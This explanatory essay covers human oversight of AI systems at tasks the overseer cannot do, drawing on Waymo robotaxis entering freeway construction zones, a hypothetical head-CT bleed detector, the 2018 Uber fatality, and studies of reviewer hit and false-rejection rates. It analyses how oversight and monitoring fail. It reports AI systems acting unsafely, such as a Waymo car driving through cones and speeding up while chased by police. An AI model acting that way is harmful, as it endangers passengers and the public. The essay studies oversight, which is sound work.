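# Human oversight of AI at tasks the overseer cannot perform, in automated driving and medicine

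## What oversight means when only the machine can do the task

Human oversight of AI is the supervision of an AI system by a person who has some power over what it does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for systems it classes as high-risk, and many ethical guidelines recommend it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that developers often build such systems to outperform human experts, who then become the overseers. Medical diagnosis is one of their examples. Sometimes the overseer could not do the system's work at all, or could not do it in time, and can only watch and then let the system go ahead or stop it.

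In May 2026 Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding along Highway 101 towards San Francisco in a driverless taxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, when it came to a construction zone. The car tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and sped up as a highway patrol car chased it. "There were signs. There were lights. There were cones," Slade said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). He could see the hazards, but as a passenger he could not steer around them. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1547* lists 13 Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed or active freeway construction zones between 11 April and 18 May. More did so later in the year, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, according to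 CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

In the medical case, a hypothetical from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a hospital uses an AI tool to look for acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or an emergency clinician then reviews the result and quickly decides what to do. A missed bleed delays treatment, while a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention. Suppose the reviewer is an emergency physician who cannot pick out a faint bleed on a scan, and the tool reports that the scan is probably clear. The physician can accept that result or reject it and call a radiologist, but cannot check it against their own reading of the scan.

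Slade saw the error but could not correct it, while the physician could reject the result immediately but might never notice that it was wrong.

Both cases involve an AI-only task, which is a task that the AI system can do in the situation at hand and the person cannot. The system still needs oversight because it can make errors. The overseer is whoever has the job of noticing and stopping those errors, whether a driver, a remote agent, a physician or a patient. Slade had not been given that job and so was not an overseer by this definition.

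Oversight can take two forms, which differ in what happens if the overseer does nothing. In monitoring, the system acts unless the overseer stops it, as with a car that keeps driving until someone brakes. In accept-or-reject review, the system's output waits for approval, as with a prescription that a physician has to sign. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and argues that if approval is routine, the person provides no oversight. Hospitals and regulators use the word "oversight" more loosely, but the paper's point is fair, because a recorded approval doesn't show that anyone checked the output.

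Gaube and colleagues list a wider range of actions an overseer might take, including correcting an output, halting a process, escalating a decision and retraining the system. On an AI-only task, the individual overseer cannot correct an output, because that means supplying a better one. That leaves refusing the output and then turning to a fallback, such as a safe stop, a delay, a further test or a referral.

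### Four kinds of inability

People say that a person "cannot" do a task for reasons that have little to do with one another, and the remedies differ accordingly.

The simplest reason an overseer cannot do a task is lack of skill. Examples are an emergency physician who never learned to read subtle head scans and a patient who consults an AI system at home and never went to medical school. Other people have the skill, so the overseer can fall back on referring the case to them if there is time.

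Lost skill is harder to spot, because a physician who leaves diagnosis to software for some years may lose the ability to do it well unaided but still hold the same licence. A 2026 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA, quoted in TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*, predicts that AI will pull further ahead of doctors partly because "AI-induced deskilling" threatens their abilities. Two of its authors are the chief executive of the health company Curai and the venture investor Vinod Khosla, so they are not neutral about whether AI should take over the work.

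The category "missing means" covers people who have the skill but lack the time, information or controls to use it. Most drivers can drive, so when the person in an automated car cannot do what the car is doing, the reason is nearly always missing means. Mike Johns faced this problem when his Waymo circled a parking lot in Phoenix for several minutes on the way to the airport. In ABC13's *Man's ride to airport takes turn after Waymo gets stuck* (2025), he wondered whether he should jump into the driver's seat, and what would happen if he did, "because the car is still in control."

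Even a person sitting at the wheel may have too little time to intervene. In March 2018 an Uber test car with an employee in the driver's seat struck and killed a pedestrian. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) retraces the last seconds from the accident investigators' report. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying the pedestrian as another vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left and warned the driver with 0.2 seconds left, which is about as long as a human reaction takes. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The driver had also been looking down for six seconds, and someone watching the road might have braked well before the warning.

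The remaining kind of limit is human, where no person can do the task, however skilled or well placed. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. Their other example is a language model that changes the code of a large software system. Even the system's developers often do not understand what a change will affect. They can test the result, or in some cases prove that it has certain properties, but watching the changes being made achieves little.

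"AI-only" therefore describes a person in a situation. Johns could presumably have driven himself out of that parking lot in his own car.

### What the person adds to the computation

Chiodo and colleagues have devised a way to specify exactly how much a human contributes to a decision that a machine mostly makes. They use the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can work out. An oracle machine is a program that can, at certain points, send a question to an oracle and receive an answer, without access to how the oracle produces it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), which also uses oracle machines, calls this black-box access and counts each question as a single step. In Chiodo and colleagues' version, the oracle is a human, who can also return an emergency-stop symbol that makes the program halt without producing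 an output.

A program might ask for the human's opinion and then ignore it, or follow a different path for each answer and still arrive at the same output. Chiodo and colleagues therefore call a query real only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches can end in more than one output. Stopping does not count as an output. They then sort systems by the number of real queries and illustrate each type with a route planner for a driver.

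In *trivial monitoring*, the process includes human queries, but none are real because the person only provides the input and approves or rejects the output. For example, a driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver accepts it or doesn't. If x is what the driver entered and g(x) is the route, the result is either g(x) or nothing, whoever the driver is. In this sense, a person who can only halt the process adds nothing to the computation. A taxi driver with thirty years in the city and a tourist on their first day get the same route for the same trip, and neither can improve a bad one.

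In *endpoint action*, there is exactly one real query to the human, and the human's answer is the output. The planner works out several routes, labels them "fastest", "most fuel efficient" and so on, and the driver picks one. If r(x) is the menu of routes and f is the driver's way of choosing, the output is f(r(x)), which depends on the driver.

*Involved interaction* includes several real queries, with no limit set beforehand. The driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may then propose a route, but it may also suggest taking the train, going on a day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

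Monitoring and accept-or-reject review, as defined above, are both forms of trivial monitoring, because the person can only let the output through or block it. Chiodo and colleagues classify the Uber car the same way. Its driver could take the wheel and steer, but the takeover ends the machine's computation, and the driving that follows is a fallback that the human performs. Despite the word "trivial", Chiodo and colleagues note that a gatekeeper at the end of the process may have a crucial safety role. Stopping a car short of a work crew, for example, is very valuable even though it doesn't produce a better route.

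Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives people more chances to catch problems and bring in their own values, though it makes the process harder to predict. Whether an overseer can use those chances on a task only the AI can do depends on what the queries are about. The driver in the sibling example supplies a purpose, a date and a travelling companion without needing to know the roads. A patient could supply symptoms and preferences to an AI doctor in the same way. But answering such questions would not let either of them check the route or the diagnosis itself. Chiodo and colleagues also observe that leaving the rest of a problem to the human in one step generally requires a more competent human than consulting the same person repeatedly.

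Designers do not always allow for an overseer who is less competent than the AI. Chiodo and colleagues looked at a published catalogue of ten design patterns for systems with a human in the loop, three of which concern systems already in use. In one of those three, the overseer either accepts the output or corrects it. None of the ten lets the overseer just abort the task, so Chiodo and colleagues argue that the catalogue in effect requires a person as capable as the AI.

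The formalism is limited because it treats people as ideal oracles. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is computationally equivalent to one menu with 2^20 entries (a little over a million), but a driver could answer the questions in a minute or two and could never use the menu.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues ask whether a real person can do the job of oversight. They start from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, and propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

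- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button on a factory robot provides it. A broken one is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone who supervises a fleet of automated vehicles may lose it if the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
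- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrules a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly has power, knowledge and self-control, and is still a bad overseer.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately left competence at the task off the list. An overseer has to recognise a risk and know one action that reduces it, which can require much less skill than doing the task. Slade could not have planned a path through a freeway closure at speed, but he knew what cones mean. In principle, then, a person can effectively oversee a task that only an AI can do. Sterz and colleagues add that effective oversight is unlikely, and perhaps impossible, without the necessary competence, and that physicians with long experience of a disease are better placed to notice a wrong diagnosis of it. Gaube and colleagues accept both experts in the task and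 people with special training in monitoring AI systems as overseers. Experiments are needed to show how well people can recognise errors in work they could not do themselves.

Set against these conditions, the kinds of inability fail in different places.

| Kind of inability | Condition that fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Epistemic access | The overseer can refuse an output but cannot tell which ones to refuse |
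| Lost skill | Epistemic access; causal power too, if stepping in means doing the task by hand | Judgement fades while formal authority stays |
| Missing means: time | Epistemic access, and in the extreme causal power | A few seconds are too short to understand a warning, and a split second is too short to act on it |
| Missing means: information | Epistemic access | The evidence of the error never reaches the overseer |
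| Missing means: controls | Causal power | The overseer sees the error and cannot act |
| Human limits | Epistemic access, unless a test can reveal errors; causal power too, if the process outruns human reactions | No substitute overseer would do better |

Epistemic access comes up in almost every row, and it is the hardest of the four to repair by adding people. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who miss an error because they are fallible from reviewers who lack the understanding to find that type of error. Further review helps only with the first problem. If an emergency physician cannot read a head scan, a second one who cannot read it either can only sign off on the result, so the check has to come from someone who can read it, such as a radiologist.

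The table omits self-control and fitting intentions because being unable to do a task does not in itself remove them. However, they often fail for other reasons. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about passengers asleep in robotaxis during Waymo's first nine months in the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). These riders were entitled to sleep, but they could not have served as a safety plan's means of stopping the car. As for intentions, Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output pass if they expect to have no good explanation for overriding it.

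### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers and clinicians use scales to describe how much a system does without a person. The standard scale for cars is in J3016, a document published by the engineering body SAE International.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
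| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout and corrects at once |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4, high automation | Does all the driving under set conditions and handles its own failures | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5, full automation | Does all the driving wherever a person could | Nothing |

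A Level 2 driver is monitoring in the strict sense. At Level 3 the driver is the fallback, and handing the driving back to that person is called a takeover. A Level 4 car such as Waymo's needs no takeover, because when it cannot safely continue it is supposed to bring itself to a stable stopped state, called the minimal risk condition. Any human help comes from outside the car.

Medicine has no scale with the same standing. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (November 2026), Liu and Liu proposed a scale from A0 to A4. An A0 system gives information and an A1 system gives advice. At A2, "human-confirmed execution", the system prepares an action, such as a drug order, and a person must authorise that particular action before it takes effect. An A3 system acts within set bounds without anyone authorising the individual case at the time. At A4, adaptive autonomous management,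 the system runs care over time and adjusts it. The grade applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product may be at A1 for one job and A3 for another. Liu and Liu do not treat the higher grades as a goal, and they say others still have to test whether independent raters would agree on the grades.

Accept-or-reject review belongs at A2. From A3 upwards, an overseer can at most monitor. Other writers draw the main line in the same place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts the step from advice to delegated execution at its own Level 3, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* separates drafting orders for a clinician's approval from placing them autonomously. The latter also recommends human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, instead of a nominal review at the end.

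Manheim and Homewood, drawing on earlier work by Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, object that scales of this sort focus on who decides and who acts, and neglect the work of making sense of a situation, which is where people in these systems tend to fail. Liu and Liu partly answer this objection by requiring that authorisation at A2 be "informed". But the emergency physician who cannot read the scan may not be able to give informed authorisation. If so, a system that waits for that physician's click is formally at A2 but works in practice much as it would at A3.

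## When the power to reject improves results

An emergency physician who cannot read a head scan can still reject an AI tool's result and call a radiologist. Some rejections will catch a bleed the tool missed, while others will take up a radiologist's time with scans the tool read correctly. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight as signal detection, a framework psychologists use to describe how well people tell a signal from noise. An overseer has a hit rate, which is the share of the system's errors they reject, and a false rejection rate, which is the share of its correct outputs they reject. Anyone can reach a 100% hit rate by rejecting everything, so the hit rate means little without the false rejection rate.

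### The veto inequality

Five quantities decide whether a veto does more good than harm:

- e, the system's error rate
- h, the overseer's hit rate
- f, the overseer's false rejection rate
- L, the cost of an error that gets through
- R, the cost of the fallback, such as a referral or a safe stop

Suppose for now that the fallback always avoids the error and that the reviewing itself costs nothing. If nobody reviews the outputs, errors cost e·L per output on average. With an overseer, the errors that still get through cost e·(1 − h)·L. Every rejection also costs R, whether it was right or wrong, which adds e·h·R + (1 − e)·f·R. Subtracting the cost with an overseer from the cost without one shows that review pays only if

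e·h·(L − R) > (1 − e)·f·R

The left side is what the overseer saves by rejecting errors, and the right side is what they waste by rejecting correct outputs. Equivalently, if p is the share of rejections that are right, review improves results when L is greater than R/p. If one rejection in eight is right, for example, the loss from an error must be more than eight times the loss from a fallback.

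In a hypothetical example, an overseer who rejects 70% of errors and 5% of correct outputs reviews 10,000 outputs from each of two systems, one ten times as reliable as the other.

| | System errs 1% of the time | System errs 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 3 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of rejections that are right | about 12% | about 1.4% |
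| Review pays if L exceeds | about 8 times R | about 72 times R |
| Rejecting everything is cheaper still if L exceeds | about 315 times R | about 3,160 times R |

The overseer is equally good in both columns, but with the better system they have fewer errors to catch and just as many correct outputs they could reject by mistake. The second column also overstates how many errors the overseer would catch, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

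The last row of the table shows a limit on how useful the overseer's judgement can be. At a 1% error rate, 30 of the 9,435 outputs the overseer accepts are still wrong. If each of those errors is worse than about 315 fallbacks, it is better to send every case to the fallback.

An overseer who cannot tell good outputs from bad rejects both at the same rate, so h = f. The inequality then simplifies to e·L > R, which is also the condition for rejecting everything to beat accepting everything. At a 1% error rate, L would have to exceed 100 times R. If L is above that threshold, an overseer who rejects a random fifth of the outputs gets a fifth of the benefit of rejecting them all. If L is below it, each rejection does more harm than good on average. Such an overseer never does better than the better of two fixed rules, accepting everything or rejecting everything, and either rule takes less effort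 to apply.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in people. The researchers showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of passport-style photographs and asked whether each pair showed one person or two. Some pairs were false matches, strangers whom a commercial face recognition algorithm had scored as the same person. The volunteers caught about 91% of the false matches that passed only a loose security setting and about 79% of those that passed a much stricter one. But they also rejected a third of the true matches, so f was about 33%. If one match in a thousand were false, a reviewer with a 79% hit rate and that false rejection rate would be worth having only if accepting a false match did at least about 420 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. The false rejection rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the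 researchers chose the hardest true matches and three-quarters of the pairs showed strangers, which may have made people more likely to answer "different".

The same arithmetic applies when the overseer is an AI system. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that check other work, with and without a detailed trace of how that work was done. The trace cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In a batch where half the items are flawed, the trace is worth adding only if a missed error is at least about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 1% of the items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to be nearly 1,500 times as harmful.

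### The time that checking takes

The time spent reviewing matters even if the overseer never rejects a correct output. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who searches an AI draft for a mistake. The longer they look, the more likely they are to find one, with diminishing returns. In Lijo's example, finding an existing mistake takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed mistake takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if the system's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

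In this model the worker chooses the hit rate by choosing how long to look. As the system improves, a worker who weighs the costs correctly spends less time checking, so mistakes keep getting through at the same 0.85% rate until the system's own error rate falls below that. Until then, a better system saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. The worker also needs to know the system's error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts in a row and find no mistakes.

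A reviewer that underestimates the error rate can miss many more errors. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures each. When its instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs.

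### What the fallback costs

The overseer's skill enters the inequality through h and f, but R matters just as much. Suppose that 12% of the emergency physician's rejections are right. If each rejection takes ten minutes of a radiologist's time, the review is worthwhile when a missed bleed does more harm than the loss of about 80 minutes of that time. If the hospital has no radiologist at night and the patient must travel to another hospital, R may be a delay of several hours for someone who might be well, and the harm from a missed bleed must be proportionally greater to justify the review. A hospital that cannot quickly teach its emergency physicians to spot faint bleeds can still lower R by putting a radiologist on call.

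R also tends to grow with the number of rejections. The overseer in the first column of the table sends 565 of 10,000 cases to the fallback, 495 of them unnecessarily. *Beyond Accuracy* points out that false alarms like these use up scarce review capacity. A radiologist with a long queue takes longer to reach the scan that shows a bleed.

The assumption that the fallback always avoids the error is often too optimistic. For instance, a driverless car that reaches its minimal risk condition in a live traffic lane has avoided one hazard but is now a hazard to other traffic. If the fallback works only half the time, L has to exceed about 16 times R instead of 8 times. If the fallback is as bad as the error, a veto cannot help, however good the overseer's judgement is.

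### When the overseer can supply an answer

A person who can do the task can also replace a rejected output with their own answer. This takes time, and some of the new answers may be wrong. Replacement reduces errors when the rejected outputs are wrong more often than the new answers.

If a radiologist rejected the same 565 outputs as the overseer in the first column, read those scans again from scratch, and got 2% of them wrong, the new readings would contain about 11 errors, compared with 70 in the tool's readings of the same scans. The 30 errors that the radiologist did not reject would bring the total to about 41, down from 100 for the tool alone.

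Suppose the reviewer has no time to read the scans again and simply reverses the tool's answer whenever they disagree with it. The only question is whether there is a bleed, so each reversal either corrects an error or creates one. The reviewer corrects 70 errors and creates 495, which raises the total from 100 to 525. With the same hit rate and false rejection rate, a physician who calls a radiologist after each rejection would leave only 30 errors, if the radiologist is always right. An overseer who does a task poorly can therefore improve results by rejecting answers, even when substituting their own would make results worse.

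### What experiments on joint performance found

Most experiments on people working with AI have tested something closer to substitution. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and the person made the final decision.

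Vaccaro and colleagues reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners working alone. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was better.

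One research team in the pooled data used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. In the inequality, skill raises h and lowers f.

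These experiments are now old for AI research, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023 taken alone. It does appear in more recent data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. Combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, because few of the experiments measured the AI alone. The AI agents may also have made coding errors that the team's small manual checks missed.

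Lie detection comes closer to an AI-only task, because people are bad at it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants had to tell deception from truth with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time, but they were right 76% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, they must have overturned at least about 15% of the model's correct judgements, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

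Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey examined this pattern in a 2025 paper, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*. Earlier research had focused mainly on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching for evidence oneself, which lowers the hit rate. With a very reliable system, the bigger problem is often that people override it when it is right, which raises the false rejection rate. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers that draws on the paper, calls this *verschlimmbessern*, a German word for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article attributes it mostly to the need to feel useful, since people responsible for a decision dislike simply approving what the system recommends. People also underestimate how accurate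 these systems are, even after seeing the figures, and will reject advice from an AI that they would have accepted from a human.

An experiment with 127 people supports the idea that the problem gets worse as systems improve. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), participants had to detect a signal with and without an automated aid, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People never used the aid as well as they could have, and they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. An overseer of an AI-only task may well face both conditions at once.

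In-Mind's article recommends that systems report their confidence and pass a case to a person only when that confidence is low or when the person is known to be good at that kind of case. The inequality shows why this could help a great deal. Suppose a system that errs 1% of the time flags 500 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and these include half of its 100 errors. The overseer with a 70% hit rate and a 5% false rejection rate, reviewing only the flagged outputs, would catch 35 errors and reject about 23 correct outputs. About 61% of the rejections would be right, and the review would improve results whenever an error was more than about 1.6 times as bad as a fallback. Nobody would review the other 50 errors, so the benefit depends on how well the system's reported confidence identifies its errors.

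These experiments do not prove that a veto fails on tasks only the AI can perform. When participants wrongly overrode the AI, the result was usually a wrong answer rather than a referral. Many of the experiments also measured overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues said in 2024 that a less accurate person may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, and they called for measures that weight different kinds of error by their consequences. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people who only supervised automated decisions tended to contribute less to the outcome than people who received advice from the automation. Supervisors may therefore do less damage than the pooled results suggest, but they may also catch fewer errors.

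### What the inequality leaves out

In the inequality, the system's error rate is fixed, but having a reviewer may change it. A developer who expects reviewers to find and report errors has a reason to test more carefully before release, and counting rejected outputs would not capture that benefit. But Sterz and colleagues mention critics who fear that human oversight serves to legitimise imperfect systems, in which case having an overseer would put more errors into use.

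The European Union's data protection supervisor expects effective oversight to promote fairness and accountability as well as prevent errors (EDPS, 2025). Someone who has lost a job or a benefit may reasonably want a person to answer for the decision, even if that person did not make it more accurate. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. An overseer whose hit rate equals their false rejection rate is in that position, because they can take the blame for an error they had no means of recognising.

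The single hit rate h also does not account for people and machines making the same mistakes. The volunteers in the face recognition study found false matches hardest to catch at the strictest security setting, where the algorithms make the fewest errors. A stricter setting removes the easy errors and leaves pairs of strangers who look alike to both the software and people. Edakoth and colleagues also found that the share of these errors that people missed varied nearly twofold between four algorithms of similar accuracy, a difference that a buyer comparing accuracy alone would not see. Overseers may not allow for shared mistakes either. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists in one study treated the AI's signal as if it were independent of their own, although two readers who rely on the same features of an image partly repeat each other.

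Finally, a rejection can be useful after the case is closed. Developers can retrain the system on the errors that overseers find, which lowers e for everyone who uses it later. Overseers can also improve if they learn how their decisions turned out. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. When people received both feedback and an explanation of the AI's output, the combination of human and AI tended to beat the better partner by 0.30. With explanations but no feedback, it fell short by 0.31. No single experiment had varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain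 the gap.

Feedback is harder to arrange for an accept-or-reject reviewer than for a participant in a laboratory. A physician who sends a scan to a radiologist soon learns whether that rejection was right. Accepted scans get no second reading, so the physician may never hear about the bleeds they missed. They can therefore learn what share of their rejections were justified, but not their hit rate.

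## Whether people can catch errors in work they could not do

A veto is useful only if the overseer catches a large enough share of the AI's errors, and it is unclear how large that share can be when only the AI can do the task. That depends largely on how hard the work is to check compared with how hard it is to produce. Some researchers think checking is usually far easier, so people could oversee systems much more capable than themselves. Others think it is far easier only for certain kinds of work.

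### The argument over checking and producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to describe how some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver has to try many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. People rely on this asymmetry all the time, as when someone who could never repair a boiler checks whether the radiators are warm.

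Wei thinks checking work can sometimes be as hard as doing it, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

The opposing view is that such exceptions are common, because checking is easy only when there is a short test and the checker knows what to test for. A layperson who tries out a website will notice a photo that fails to load, but not that the site stores passwords where a thief could read them, because nothing on the screen shows it and they don't know to look. A programmer who wants to write a safe program can choose a simple design they understand, while a reviewer has to check whatever design they are given and consider every input it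 might receive. In an extreme case from computability theory, it is easy to write a program that obviously stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

One reply is that a reviewer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This works well when clear versions exist, but the reviewer will also send back sound programs they do not understand, which raises the false rejection rate along with the hit rate. On an AI-only task, the reviewer might have to send back nearly everything. Similarly, an emergency physician who rejected every scan result they could not confirm would gain little over sending all the scans to a radiologist.

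Confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. An expert may need months to find a security hole in a large program, but can then prove it exists by breaking in while the reviewer watches. One AI system could therefore search another's work for flaws, leaving the overseer to judge only the flaws it reports. If it reports none, the work may be sound or the search may have missed something, so the overseer needs to know how good the search is before accepting the work.

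Defenders of checking also argue that it does not have to catch every error to be useful. A fair chance of getting caught can deter a person from fraud, and checkers who catch only 30% of errors will still soon expose a system that errs often. This is a good reason to check a system's work over thousands of cases, but checking does little for a patient when both the system and the checker miss a bleed.

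### A hard problem with a quick check

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. The conjecture is about maps that use only polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two different inputs close enough together never give the same output. The conjecture implied that two inputs far apart could not do so either.

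The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and gives three outputs:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why these formulas were hard to find. For the determinant to be constant, polynomials of this degree must satisfy 1,329 equations, but a general polynomial of that degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

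Checking them takes two steps. The first, which needs only arithmetic with fractions, is to show that two different inputs give the same output. With the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). With the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, both of which equal 0, so the output is again (−1/4, 0, 0).

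The other step is to show that the determinant is constant. It equals −2 everywhere, which a student who knows some calculus can confirm patiently by hand or with algebra software. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Their entry is dated the same day as Alpöge's announcement, and other people also published checks that day.

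So someone who could never have found this map can check it in an afternoon. They have to rely on mathematicians for the statement of the conjecture, and the check won't show why the map works. Tao wrote that in this form it looks like "a massive miracle", and he needed a long post to explain it in more geometric terms. Checking is also easier because the result is a counterexample, and a single case is enough to refute a claim about all maps. If Fable had produced a proof that the conjecture was true, a human checker would have had to follow the whole argument or trust a program like Isabelle to check it.

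### What makes work checkable

When an AI tool reports that a head scan is probably clear, the emergency physician can't check the answer the way one checks a solution to an equation, by putting in the numbers. If the patient goes home and recovers, the tool may have been right, or it may have missed a small bleed that stopped by itself. If the patient gets worse a week later, the cause may be something else. Driving decisions have the same problem. If a car merges into a narrow gap without incident, it may have judged the gap well or been lucky, and a passenger who would have waited can't tell which. A crash would settle the question, but by then the passenger could no longer stop the merge.

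The Jacobian counterexample is easy to check because of four things that are partly or wholly missing from the scan and the merge. One is a standard that the overseer can apply. Anyone can learn the rules of sudoku in a minute, but only someone who can read scans can tell whether an image meets the standard for a clear scan. A single task can involve both errors that the overseer can recognize and errors that they can't. Elliot Slade, the Waymo passenger, could see that his car should not drive through cones, but he might not have noticed that it was following the car in front slightly too closely for a wet road.

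The overseer also needs a test that they can finish in the time available and that would give a different result if the work were wrong. Reading the AI's explanation often doesn't meet this standard, because an explanation of a wrong answer can sound as good as an explanation of a right one. A ten-minute test is useful for checking a prescription but too slow for checking a car's lane merge.

Errors are easier to catch when they are local, meaning the overseer can see the mistake in one place without understanding the rest. A wrong digit in a sudoku, for example, produces a repeated number in some row, column or box. But a diagnosis can be wrong even when every sentence of its explanation is true, because the explanation leaves out a disease that fits the symptoms better. Even a local error is hard to find if the overseer has to search a million lines of code without knowing where to start.

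Finally, seeing outcomes soon helps overseers stop harm before it spreads and learn which errors they missed.

These conditions overlap with those that Wei thinks make a task easy for AI to learn, which include an agreed standard and a fast, reliable check. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If he is right, AI will improve fastest on work that overseers can check.

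People can make work easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of tests for a piece of code. Someone with the skill does the hard part once, and people without it can then check any number of answers. This helps less with a new patient, because nobody has worked out the right answer in advance.

### Finding a planted error

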